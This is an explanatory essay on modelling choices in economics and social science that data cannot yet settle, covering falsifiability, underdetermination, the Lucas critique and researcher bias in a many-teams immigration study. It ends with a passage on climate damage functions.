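# Untestable modelling choices in social science: how taste and assumption shape models that cannot yet be checked

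## What is a modelling choice that no test can settle yet?

A model in the social sciences is a simplified description of a social process, usually written as equations, that its builders use to draw conclusions. Governments and researchers use models to estimate what climate change will cost, how fast an economy run by AI might grow, or how many people will be alive in 2100. The modeller has to decide what to include and what form the model should take, and for outcomes that far in the future, present data are often consistent with several choices. The modeller picks one anyway, because the model can't produce an estimate otherwise. Philosophers of science, economists and earth scientists have all written about this problem, mostly in separate literatures.

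Every model leaves things out on purpose. Morgan and Knuuttila (2008), in *Models and Modelling in Economics*, trace the usual defence of this back to John Stuart Mill: the economist isolates a few causes to work out what they would do alone. But they also note that modellers often set some quantity to zero or infinity to make the equations solvable. A reader who sees only the finished equations can't easily tell whether a factor was left out because it hardly matters or because it made the mathematics too hard.

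### One town, three curves

Take a town of 50,000 people that grew by 1,000 last year. The council is planning sewers and wants to know what the population will be in 75 years.

The modeller first chooses the model's features, meaning its mechanisms and variables. A simple model of the town's population tracks births and deaths, and a fuller one adds people moving in and out, or the supply of building land. Morgan and Knuuttila report that the historian of economics Marcel Boumans sorts omitted factors into three kinds. The modeller assumes that some are absent (for example, a catastrophic flood), some are present but too small to matter (the few residents who emigrate each year), and some are present but unchanging (the municipal boundary).

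The next choice is the functional form, the mathematical shape of each relation. The town might add the same number of people every year (a straight line), grow by the same percentage every year (a curve that steepens), or follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as the land runs out. Parameters are the numbers inside the chosen shape, such as 1,000 people a year, 2 per cent a year, or a ceiling of 100,000. The three shapes give the following results when they all start at 50,000 and add 1,000 people in the first year.

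| Functional form | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 1,000 people a year | 55,000 | 60,000 | 125,000 |
| Constant growth of 2 per cent a year | 55,200 | 61,000 | 221,000 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 | 55,000 | 59,900 | 95,300 |

After ten years the forms differ by about 1,100 people, a gap that one bad year at the local factory could hide. After 75 years the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. Parameters matter as well (growth of 1.5 per cent instead of 2 reduces the 221,000 to about 153,000), but the council can at least measure recent growth. The S-curve bends away from the others decades from now, so there are no measurements yet to check it against.

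The three kinds of choice shade into one another. Leaving migration out gives the same result as putting it in with a parameter of zero, and the ceiling is really a feature, scarce land, that enters through the functional form. The distinction still earns its keep because of the order in which economists work. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), writes the standard model of an economy as

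y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside influences such as tax rates, ε for random shocks, θ for the list of parameters, and F for the functional form. Somebody specifies the variables and F in advance, and then the statistician estimates θ from past data. More data of the same sort sharpen θ. They do much less for F in a range that nobody has yet observed. Doubt about F and about the list of variables goes by the name of structural uncertainty, and a margin of error around θ leaves it out altogether.

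### What a failed prediction refutes

The best-known account of testing is the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability, which holds that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that this idea rests on an asymmetry, in that one genuine exception refutes a universal law but no number of agreeing cases proves it. Einstein's theory impressed Popper because it implied that light bends near massive bodies, which physicists then had reason to think improbable, and because Eddington's 1919 observations could have refuted it. Psychoanalysis did not impress him because he could think of no human behaviour that its followers would have to count against it. He also wanted people to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation.

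The forecast of 221,000 townspeople meets this standard, because a headcount at the end of the 75 years could refute it. Most long-range models are falsifiable in the same way, but the test comes too late to be useful. In this case, the sewers will have been built long before anyone can do the count.

Even when a test becomes possible, its result may not settle the choice. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, because the observation might be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already gone further in 1906. He argued that a hypothesis implies nothing observable until a scientist combines it with many others, about the instruments, the surroundings and so on. A failed prediction therefore shows that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which one.

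The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells two classic cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and questioned the assumption that the sun had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, because the fault was in Newton's theory, and a satisfactory explanation had to wait for Einstein. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, hence the name "Duhem-Quine thesis", though the book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* cautions that the two men understood the idea quite differently.

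Suppose a census five years from now counts 52,000 people in the town, where all three curves predicted about 55,000. The birth rate may have fallen, fewer people may have moved in, or the census may have missed some students. Defenders of each curve can lower one parameter to fit the new count, so the census doesn't settle their disagreement about 2100.

Some sociologists of science have concluded from reasoning like this that scientists' interests and allegiances determine what they believe. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this argument relies on an ambiguity, since evidence that fails to single out one theory may still rule out many others. His objection applies to models too. The data can't show which of the three curves is right, but they easily rule out a fourth in which the town doubles every year.

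### Four ways to escape a test

The simplest reason nobody can test a modelling choice yet is that the outcome it helps predict hasn't happened. Nobody can decisively check a model's predictions for 2100 until that year, so its builders lack the daily correction that weather forecasters get.

A subtler difficulty is that the future may not work like the past. This is the Lucas critique, and the standard example is the Phillips curve, an estimated relation in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. By the early 1970s economists were using forecasting models that contained such a curve to ask what permanently higher inflation would do for jobs. Lucas built a small model to show how the relation could be perfectly real in the data and useless for this purpose. In it, suppliers see the price of their own product at once but learn the general price level only later, so they mistake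 part of any unexpected inflation for a rise in what their own goods are worth, and they produce more. Simplified a little, the result is

output = trend + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While expected inflation is constant, a statistician will find that output rises with inflation, with a steady slope b, and will forecast quite well from one quarter to the next. Suppose the government then permanently raises average inflation by five points. Once people understand this, expected inflation also rises by five points, the gap between actual and expected inflation again averages zero, and average output is no higher than before. In Lucas's model, b also shrinks as the price level becomes more volatile, because suppliers learn to attribute more of any price change to general inflation.

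Lucas made the same point about investment. A tax credit that firms expect to end gives them a reason to invest at once that a permanent credit does not. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas put the effect at roughly 4.5 times what an estimate assuming permanence would give, though he expected a somewhat smaller ratio in a model with realistic delays. Because θ depends on the policy, a model that fits the data well under one policy can go wrong under another. Lucas still thought economists could forecast responses to clear and well-understood rules. Keynesian economists disputed how much of the 1970s his argument explained. But a model fitted to the last seventy years and run to 2100 has to assume that behaviour holds steady through changes much larger than a tax credit.

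Some modelling choices cannot be tested because there is only one history to test them against. A researcher can compare towns that ran out of land with towns that didn't, but the planet has one climate, one world economy and one population path, and nobody can run it again with a different policy. The problem is worst when the forecast is a probability. If a modeller gives a 10 per cent chance of economic collapse this century, neither a collapse nor its absence would show that the figure was wrong.

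Popper went further and held that unconditional prediction in the social sciences is impossible, because history results from human actions whose consequences nobody can foresee. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, thinks this critique goes too far. Most modellers of 2100 avoid the problem anyway by making conditional forecasts, such as how much damage a given emissions path would cause. These forecasts are more defensible but harder to test, because if the condition is never met, they can't be checked against what happened.

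The last reason is that some modelling choices are value judgements, which data can't settle. If the council must choose between building for 95,000 people and building for 221,000, it has to weigh the waste of empty pipes against the harm of overflowing ones, and the interests of today's ratepayers against those of residents not yet born. Economists express the second comparison as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs. Such judgements are built into a model whenever its output is a "best" policy or a total cost, and a reader who sees only the final number may not notice them.

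### Never, not yet, or nobody looked

People say "you can't test that" about three quite different situations.

Some choices are untestable in principle, such as the council's weighting of future residents or any choice between theories that imply exactly the same observations in every circumstance. *Underdetermination in Science* notes that no new data could ever decide between such theories.

Other choices are untestable only for now. The land ceiling is one, because we may later see whether the town's growth slows as it approaches 100,000. Philosophers call this transient underdetermination. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes cholera, for example, physicians could attribute the disease to contagion, heredity or breathing in decaying organic matter. On the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki's reading, the data available then were not enough on their own to decide among these explanations,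 but later data were.

The remaining choices could be tested but have not been. Lucas noticed that forecasters of the 1970s fitted their models to figures from 1947 onwards and rarely checked them against the annual series for 1929 to 1946, which was publicly available and covered the Depression and a world war. In the town's case, someone could visit a neighbouring valley that filled up thirty years ago and see what happened to its growth. Calling an assumption untestable is easier than testing it, so the label deserves some suspicion.

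What counts as untestable changes over time. A modelling choice about the year 2100 will be partly testable by 2050, and a clever comparison can show that a choice thought untestable could have been tested already.

### Why a good fit does not verify a model

A modeller might answer all this by pointing to how closely the model reproduces the past. The classic reply comes from an earth sciences paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz. At the time, American agencies were relying on computer models to judge a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the people running such models called them "verified" or "validated".

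The three argued that verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, one in which every component is independently known to be correct. A mathematical proof is closed, but a model of water moving through rock is open because the modeller knows the inputs only in part, the measurements rest on further assumptions, and the model leaves out processes smaller than its grid. They illustrated this with a promise. Somebody says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because of a death in the family. The speaker's absence shows that the statement was incomplete, not that it was insincere.

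Suppose someone stays home to revise a paper whenever it rains. Finding them at home revising doesn't prove that it is raining, since they might also revise in sunshine. An analyst makes the same mistake by concluding that a model is right because the data match its predictions. Another model might have produced the same data, or two errors inside the model might have cancelled out.

Tuning a model on half the record and checking it on the other half helps less than one would hope. Oreskes and colleagues observe that in practice the check usually fails, the modeller adjusts the parameters again, and the check becomes more tuning. They prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and is always partial, and they suppose that the same holds for economic models. If anything, economists have a harder problem, because people's knowledge of economics affects how they behave, as Morgan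 and Knuuttila point out, whereas groundwater does not react to forecasts about it.

Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, call the claim that validation is impossible "hardly news", because statisticians have known for decades that one can never prove a hypothesis, only fail to reject it. They see validation as gradually building trust by testing a model repeatedly, giving more credit for novel tests than for repetitions, and staying ready to find a fatal flaw. They add that physics does well by predicting only coarse quantities, such as the behaviour of a gas rather than of each molecule. This is a good reply where new tests keep coming, and it is fairly close to what Oreskes and colleagues mean by confirmation. But the procedure needs new observations of what the model is meant to predict, and a model of 2100 can so far be tested only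 on its performance up to today.

### Friedman's answer, and the year 2100

Economists have a traditional answer to the charge that their choices are arbitrary. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His best-known example, reprinted by Evonomics, is the expert billiard player. A theorist can predict the player's shots by assuming that the player instantly calculates the angles from the formulas of physics. No player does this, but the assumption works because someone who couldn't reach much the same result by other means would not be an expert.

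Every model omits and distorts, so lack of realism can't in itself be an objection to a model, and checking its predictions is a sensible way to find out which distortions do harm. Economists have argued for decades about how far Milton Friedman meant to take this point, which Paul Samuelson mocked as the "F-twist", but its core describes how many of them work.

The three curves for the town give 59,900, 60,000 and 61,000 after ten years, and if the census then finds 60,300, all three have predicted well. But the council cares about the prediction for year 75, which cannot be checked for another 65 years. Short-range accuracy helps weed out the worst models, but using it to judge long-range accuracy assumes that whatever makes a model accurate over ten years also makes it accurate over seventy-five. No one can check that assumption today either. The Phillips curve's short-range success, for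 example, did not carry over to the longer run. The billiards analogy is misleading here because spectators have watched experts play thousands of shots, while nobody has watched a world economy pass through three degrees of warming.

Friedman conceded that the choice among hypotheses equally consistent with the evidence must be to some extent arbitrary, and he suggested simplicity and fruitfulness as guides. But his rule excludes judging a model by its assumptions, which are the one thing people can examine before 2100. A map showing steep hills on three sides of the town would be a decent reason to prefer the curve with a ceiling. Because that reason concerns realism, someone who followed Friedman strictly would have to ignore the map.

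Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models nobody can verify are mainly of heuristic value, as guides to further study, and that they serve best when they challenge what their users already believe. (The statistician James Hodges has catalogued other uses for unvalidated models.) They also argue that when models fit equally well, people must choose between them on grounds beyond the evidence, such as symmetry, simplicity and elegance, "or personal, political, or metaphysical preferences". The philosopher Martin Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, turns this into a research method: when the data don't favour one rival account over another, we can learn which non-empirical values scientists hold from the account they go on to accept.

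## Where do modellers' preferences come from?

When several models fit the data equally well, the modeller's preferences help decide which one the public sees. Economists have described the origins of these preferences in some detail, often while criticising other economists, so most of the evidence is testimony and history. There are also experiments on the role of political views, but researchers still disagree about what they found.

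### What the mathematics allows

In the 1940s and 1950s many economists thought that a country could stay poor without a coordinated start to its industries. A modern factory makes money only if enough people earn modern wages to buy its goods, and few people do until there are many modern factories. Rosenstein-Rodan set out the idea in 1943 with the example of 20,000 workers leaving the land for a large new shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money alone, but it could make a profit if factories in many other industries opened at the same time. Nobody had refuted this sort of theory, but the economist Krugman recalls in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* that by the time he was a student in the 1970s it seemed incomprehensible rather than wrong.

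Rosenstein-Rodan's paper was hard to model because it relied on economies of scale, the fall in cost per shoe as the factory gets bigger. Economies of scale favour a few large firms that can influence prices, and until about 1975 economists could model a whole economy only by assuming perfect competition, in which every firm is too small to do so. Krugman imagines how the paper would have been received after 1960. A critic asks why the owner doesn't build a smaller factory. Rosenstein-Rodan answers that small factories cost too much per shoe, and the critic replies that this means imperfect competition, which nobody can model, so the paper makes no sense. Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus farm labour, by contrast, inspired a huge literature, although Krugman thinks the evidence for its main assumption was weak. Lewis had left out economies of scale, so theorists could work on his theory with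 the tools they had.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny published a formal version of Rosenstein-Rodan's story in 1989. Krugman's simplified account of it needs only arithmetic, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose each industry has 100 workers. With traditional methods a worker makes one unit, which sells for 1, so the industry makes 100 units. A modern factory needs 40 workers before it makes anything and then half a worker per unit, and it has to pay 15 per cent more than the traditional wage of 1 to attract staff. One modern factory in an otherwise traditional economy can sell 100 units. That takes 90 workers and a wage bill of 103.5, so it loses money and nobody builds it. If every industry modernises at once, each uses its 100 workers to make 120 units and pays 115 in wages. They all make a profit, and people have the income to buy the extra goods. With a wage premium below about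 11 per cent this economy would industrialise unaided, and above 20 per cent it never would, so the trap exists only between those two levels.

The formal version thus corrected the verbal one, which had made the trap sound inevitable. For this reason Krugman thinks economists were broadly right to insist on models, and he compares their lost theory to old maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century European mapmakers filled the interior with travellers' tales, some true (Timbuktu, the Niger) and some about men with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers had higher standards and left out both, so the interior went blank until explorers arrived with sextants. Krugman has a stake in the argument, since he made his name by bringing economies of scale into models of trade. But even by his account, the loss did serious harm. A view of the world without economies of scale took over development economics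 and, through the World Bank and other institutions, much of actual policy, although the model that would have rescued the lost theory takes up only three pages.

### A liking for simple models

*The Seven Properties of Good Models* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2008) lists the qualities economists look for in a model: parsimony (few special assumptions and few adjustable numbers), tractability (the equations can be solved), conceptual insight, generalisability, falsifiability, consistency with the data so far, and predictive precision. Almost no economic model has all seven, and some of them conflict. For example, the most general form of the theory that people's choices reveal their preferences fits any behaviour, so no observation can falsify it.

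One practical argument for parsimony comes from a simulation that generates points along a gentle wave, adds random noise, and fits a flexible curve to the first 50. The curve follows those points closely but fits the rest badly. A modeller whose model has many adjustable parts can match almost any set of facts, deliberately or without noticing. A preference for simple models limits this, and so helps protect against the modeller's other preferences.

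Simplicity gives only limited help in choosing a model, though. In the example of the town, the straight line and the constant percentage each need one number to describe growth, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, although their long-range forecasts are far apart. The S-curve needs a second number, the ceiling, so someone who always prefers the simplest model will reject it even if the map shows that hills leave the town little room to grow.

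Gabaix and Laibson observe that economists readily accept the first four properties on their list but have not all accepted the last three, which connect a model to data. They suspect this is because people celebrate what they do best, and economists have been better at elegant mathematics than at precise and accurate forecasts. Someone modelling the year 2100 can make little use of the last three properties, so the first four influence the result more than they would in a forecast for next year.

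### Steady growth by assumption

Some preferences are habits of a whole field. Growth theorists like models in which the economy eventually grows at a constant percentage rate for ever, which they call balanced growth. The habit has some support, because output per head in the United States has grown by very roughly 2 per cent a year for more than a century. But a model gives this result only if one of its parameters takes an exact value. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, starts from the equation at the core of many growth models:

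dX/dt = α X^φ

Here X is whatever drives growth, such as machines, skills or ideas. The left side is how fast X increases, α sets the general pace, and φ determines how much the existing stock of X helps to produce more X. The table shows what happens when X starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year.

| Value of φ | X after 25 years | X after 100 years | X after 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
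| 0.9 | 1.63 | 6.2 | 357 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 9.3 | about 9.8 million |

Growth is steady only if φ = 1. If φ is lower, the growth rate falls towards zero, and if it is higher, X becomes infinite in finite time (in year 500 in the bottom row). Growiec calls a requirement like this a knife-edge condition, because it allows only one exact value. He adds that no real data could ever lead a statistician to reject a sufficiently small departure from 1. Data can therefore never show that φ is exactly 1, although they can rule out values further away.

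In 1988 Robert Lucas built a growth model around human capital, meaning people's skills. Following an earlier model by Uzawa, he gave the skills equation an exponent of exactly 1. He recommended this formulation because it produces sustained growth in income per head, so he chose the assumption for its result. The economist Charles Jones later objected that an exponent of 1 for ideas was arbitrary and didn't fit the figures on research and productivity. Jones kept steady growth in his own model but put the exponent of 1 in the equation for population instead, arguing that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Robert Solow doubted this too, since birth rates can depend on how many people there already are. Others have argued from newer evidence that the original equation for ideas was roughly right.

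Growiec's main result is that abandoning steady growth would not remove the problem. Suppose a theorist decides in advance that the economy must follow some smooth path, whether exponential, S-shaped or anything else, and builds equations that the path satisfies exactly. Adding even a tiny constant to one of the equations means the path no longer satisfies them. So any model built to reproduce a chosen path depends on at least one exact assumption. The result gives no reason to prefer another pattern to steady growth, but when a growth model run far into the future shows steady growth, the theorist may have chosen that pattern before writing the first equation.

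### What gets published

Habits like this last partly because academic careers reward them. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) proposes that economics rewards "hard" work, roughly the kind that lends itself to precise mathematics or measurement, and penalises "soft" work, so economists neglect important topics that they can't approach in a hard way. In Krugman's story, theorists of the 1960s left out economies of scale because nobody could model them. Under Akerlof's incentives, a researcher may avoid even a topic they understand well for the sake of a promotion. He recommends that economists reconsider how they publish and promote, and that they tolerate a much wider range of work.

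One economist who writes about advanced AI gave a first-hand account of publishing in the field, in an online reply to a critique of economists' assumptions about AI. The economist said that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and journal editors play safe, so a paper on AI that might transform the economy is very hard to publish, while a small modification of an existing model gets through much more easily. The economist's own model drops the usual division of inputs into capital and labour. This is one person's report, and people who write unusual papers have a motive to blame reviewers. But if the report is typical, a survey of published models would make economists' opinions about AI look more uniform than they are.

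### Policy views and academic camps

Paul Romer, whose own theory attributes economic growth to new ideas, coined the word "mathiness" in 2015 for a style of writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. An author can then prove something narrow in the symbols and suggest something much broader in the words. Romer was criticising growth theorists who still assumed perfect competition. He objected that new ideas cost a lot to produce and almost nothing to reuse, so a firm that can't charge more than the cost of making one more copy never recovers its research spending. By then economists had the tools that Rosenstein-Rodan's followers had lacked, so difficulty no longer excused the assumption. Romer thought it survived because mathiness lets "academic politics masquerade as science".

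Academic politics differs from party politics, since a theorist may defend perfect competition out of loyalty to teachers and colleagues while having no particular view on taxes. But models with perfect competition also tend to imply that markets should be left alone, so academic and political motives often lead to the same choice, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. Romer was also a party to the dispute, with a rival theory. Krugman thinks the loudest critics of economic models are often politically motivated and attack a model's assumptions because they dislike its conclusion. Both may be right about some of their opponents, but neither supports his claim with measurements.

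In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu tested whether economists' findings are related to their politics. They took economists whose politics were visible from things like campaign donations, trained a program to predict those politics from the phrases in their articles, and applied it to the rest of the profession. They then collected published estimates of numbers that matter for policy, and found that the estimates tended to suit the politics the program had inferred. For example, the ideal top tax rate depends on how strongly high earners' taxable income responds to tax. Moving from the most left-leaning author's estimate of that response to the most right-leaning author's lowered the ideal rate from 84 to 58 per cent. The gap is large, but the evidence is a correlation, and the research may have shaped the politics. Someone whose research convinces them that high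 taxes do great damage has a reason to move to the right.

Experiments can deal with this problem by randomly assigning what each participant sees. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two on peer review. In the first, psychologists each assessed one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported that the activists were better off psychologically than other students, and the other reported that they were worse off. Left-leaning reviewers rated the favourable version more highly. In the second, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. These results are fairly clean, but they concern how researchers judge finished work, not how they build models.

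### One question, 71 teams

In the best-known experiment on how researchers make modelling choices, published in 2022, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke gave many teams of social scientists, mostly sociologists and political scientists, the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the work of 71 of these teams, with 158 members in total. Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then chose its own specifications. Together they estimated 1,253 models, and no two teams got the same set of results, which ranged overall from strongly negative to strongly positive.

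Before the teams began working with the data, the organisers asked every member whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The original analysis concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the spread in results. Borjas and Breznau disagree, because that analysis compared teams while holding their modelling choices constant. If a team's opinions influence its results through the model it picks, comparing only teams with similar models removes much of the effect of those opinions.

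Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 9 that opposed it and 31 in the middle. On average, the teams in favour estimated that immigration had a slightly positive effect on support for welfare (0.014), and the teams opposed estimated a slightly negative one (−0.019). The difference was clearer among the statistically significant results. Of the estimates from teams opposed to immigration, 11.9 per cent were significant and negative, against 2.8 per cent from teams in favour. After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between these two groups at 0.085, enough to move an estimate from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all results.

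Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of that gap. The teams had to decide whether to merge the survey's questions on jobs, health and so on into one score, and whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as yearly net migration. They also had to decide which countries and which survey years to include, and whether to use a type of regression that allows for differences between countries and years. A competent researcher could defend different answers to each of these questions. No single choice changed the results much, but certain combinations did. Only teams opposed to immigration used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only teams in favour used those that gave the most positive.

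Nobody knows how the teams arrived at their combinations. Borjas and Breznau suggest that, because research takes effort, people may stop looking once they find a result that makes a good story. A sceptic about immigration and an enthusiast would then stop at different points without either feeling that they had cheated.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but traced the result to what they consider a coding error. The adjustment for discipline compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category has no influence on the estimate. Four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis, were alone in their categories. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no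 longer significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, gives more of their case. Without the adjustment for discipline, there was hardly any link between opinions and results, and Auspurg and Brüderl argue that an effect that appears only after such an adjustment needs a theoretical reason.

Borjas and Breznau had argued that academic training may shape both a researcher's politics and their methods, so leaving discipline out could hide a real effect. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, they say that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and that their critics present no new evidence. They had also run 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect, by a lenient standard of significance, in 88 per cent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found one in a third of them, all close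 to the original analysis. Running every reasonable combination of choices, which methodologists call multiverse analysis, evidently does not end disagreement about which combinations are reasonable.

A reader commenting on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. So it isn't obvious which answer a researcher in favour of immigration would want to find.

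No one disputes that capable people with the same data and the same question got estimates of opposite sign. The evidence that their political views explain part of this spread is much weaker. It rests on nine teams at one end, on opinions that were not randomly assigned, and on one disputed adjustment.

Another result from the experiment fits the other sources of taste better. Four or five fellow participants graded each team's research design without seeing its results. On a standardised scale, designs from the middle group averaged 0.35, those from teams opposed to immigration 0.03, and those from teams in favour −0.33. Borjas and Breznau take this partly as a sign that ideology lowers quality. But they acknowledge that the graders may have preferred conventional designs, close to the study everyone had just reproduced, and that an unconventional design may be nearer the truth. If the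 graders did prefer conventional designs, they behaved much like the journal reviewers in the AI economist's complaint.

All of this concerns questions that data can at least partly answer. The estimates in the immigration experiment clustered around zero, perhaps because everyone started from the same earlier result. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a forecast for 2100, where there is no survey to bring the teams' estimates closer together. Preferences might matter more there, but they might also be harder to detect, because modellers who know they are guessing may all copy the same standard model.

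### Kuhn's defence of judgement

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn would have found most of these preferences acceptable. In "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977) he listed five qualities by which scientists judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning the capacity to lead to new discoveries. Scientists learn to recognise these qualities from examples during their training. Kuhn argued that they work as values rather than rules. Two scientists who share all five may still choose different theories, because the qualities are imprecise and can conflict.

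His main example was the choice between Copernicus, who placed the sun at the centre, and Ptolemy, who placed the earth there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it decades later. It was simpler in one sense, since it needed fewer circles to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Ptolemy's system fitted better with the rest of the physics of the day, which explained why stones fall by putting the earth at the centre, so an astronomer in 1560 could reasonably have chosen either.

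Kuhn thought science needs this looseness in how scientists choose theories. If every scientist applied the same formula, they would all abandon an old theory at once, or nobody would work on a new one while it still performed worse. Disagreement spreads the risk of backing the wrong theory. This is a good defence of Gabaix and Laibson's parsimony and generalisability, and to some extent of the growth theorists' habits, since a field that revised its basic equations every year would learn little from any of them. It is a weaker defence of choosing a model because it will please an editor or support a policy, although Kuhn accepted that biography and personality influence scientists' choices.

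Kuhn's example also depends on feedback that people modelling the year 2100 do not have. Astronomers eventually learned from Kepler's tables which of their judgements had been good, and later generations trained on the result. Spreading risk also requires scientists to back different theories. If unfamiliar models of AI are as hard to publish as one economist reports, economists are spreading less of the risk than Kuhn's argument requires.

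## How much can one choice change the estimated cost of climate change?

In a comparison similar to the immigration experiment, researchers have run the same historical data through hundreds of competing equations to project the effects of climate change in 2100, and published the results side by side. One choice, about how long the damage from a hot year lasts, changes the estimated cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide from about $10 to $1,000.

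### From emissions to lost output

An integrated assessment model links the economy and the climate in a chain of calculations. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that economists use to price emissions. The model projects population, income and emissions, then calculates how much warming those emissions will cause. The main parameter at that step is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The model then converts the warming into money lost and applies a discount rate, because the losses fall in different decades. To price a ton of carbon dioxide, the modeller runs the chain twice, adds a small pulse of emissions to the second run, and divides the extra damage by the size of the pulse. Economists call the result the social cost of carbon.

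The step from warming to money relies on a damage function, an equation that gives the share of output lost at each level of warming. A common form is

loss = k × W²

where W is the warming in degrees and k is a parameter. Suppose three degrees of warming would cost 3 per cent of output. Then k is one third, and six degrees would cost 12 per cent. A straight line through the same point gives 6 per cent at six degrees, and a cubic curve gives 24. The starting figure of 3 per cent is a guess too.

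Economists have two main ways of estimating the cost of climate change. One is to add up the estimated damage to farming, coasts, energy bills, health and so on, which leaves out any damage nobody has been able to estimate. The other is to compare each country's gross domestic product (GDP) in its hotter and cooler years. This captures every effect that passes through markets but doesn't show how temperature causes them. It also assumes that an economy will respond to a lasting change in climate roughly as it responds to a temporary hot spell.

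### Does heat lower the level of output or its growth?

Suppose output normally grows by 2 per cent a year, and a year that is one degree hotter than usual cuts output by 1 per cent. If the heat only spoiled a harvest and slowed some outdoor work, output returns to its old path once temperatures return to normal. Economists call this a level effect. There is a growth effect if the heat also reduced investment or research that later growth builds on, because output then grows by 2 per cent again from a lower base and never gets back to its old path.

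The difference is small for one hot year but large when the extra degree is permanent, because a growth effect then keeps growth a percentage point lower every year.

| Years of lasting warming | Output without warming | With a 1 per cent level effect | With growth of 1 per cent instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 110.5 |
| 75 | 441.6 | 437.2 | 210.9 |

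Output starts at 100 in every column. After one year, the two kinds of damage have reduced it by the same amount. After 75 years, the level effect has left the economy 1 per cent smaller and the growth effect has left it 52 per cent smaller. Even a growth effect of a tenth of a percentage point, far too small to notice in any one country's figures, would leave the economy about 7 per cent smaller.

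Unlike the town's land ceiling, this choice is partly testable now. Write T(t) for how many degrees hotter than normal year t is, and let

growth(t) = 2 + a × T(t) + b × T(t−1)

In the example, a is −1. If b is zero, every hot year takes a point off growth and the loss is permanent, which is a growth effect. If b is +1, the −1 and +1 cancel in the second year of a lasting warm spell and growth returns to 2 per cent, which is a level effect. So a researcher can check whether growth rebounds after a hot year, but hot years tend to follow hot years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of this year's heat from the effect of last year's.

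### Eight hundred versions of one equation

In the best-known estimate, published in *Nature* in 2015, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel projected that unchecked warming would leave world income 23 per cent lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. They treated the damage as a growth effect and fitted a curve in which growth rises with temperature up to a yearly average of 13°C and then falls. Dell, Jones and Olken had used similar data in 2012 but fitted a straight line. They found that heat hurt only poor countries, and they declined to turn this into a forecast for the coming century.

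Economic theory doesn't dictate either shape. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, therefore took the data that Burke and colleagues had used, covering 166 countries from 1960 to 2010, and estimated 800 specifications that an economist might reasonably have chosen. They varied four things:

- The shape of the relation to temperature and to rainfall. Each could be absent, a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic or a flexible curve made of joined pieces, which gives 25 combinations.
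- Whether the weather affects the level of output or its growth.
- Whether the weather of the previous three years also counts.
- How to allow for everything else that changes over time. The model could treat worldwide or regional shocks as common to all the countries concerned, and could give each country no trend of its own or one of three kinds, which makes eight combinations.

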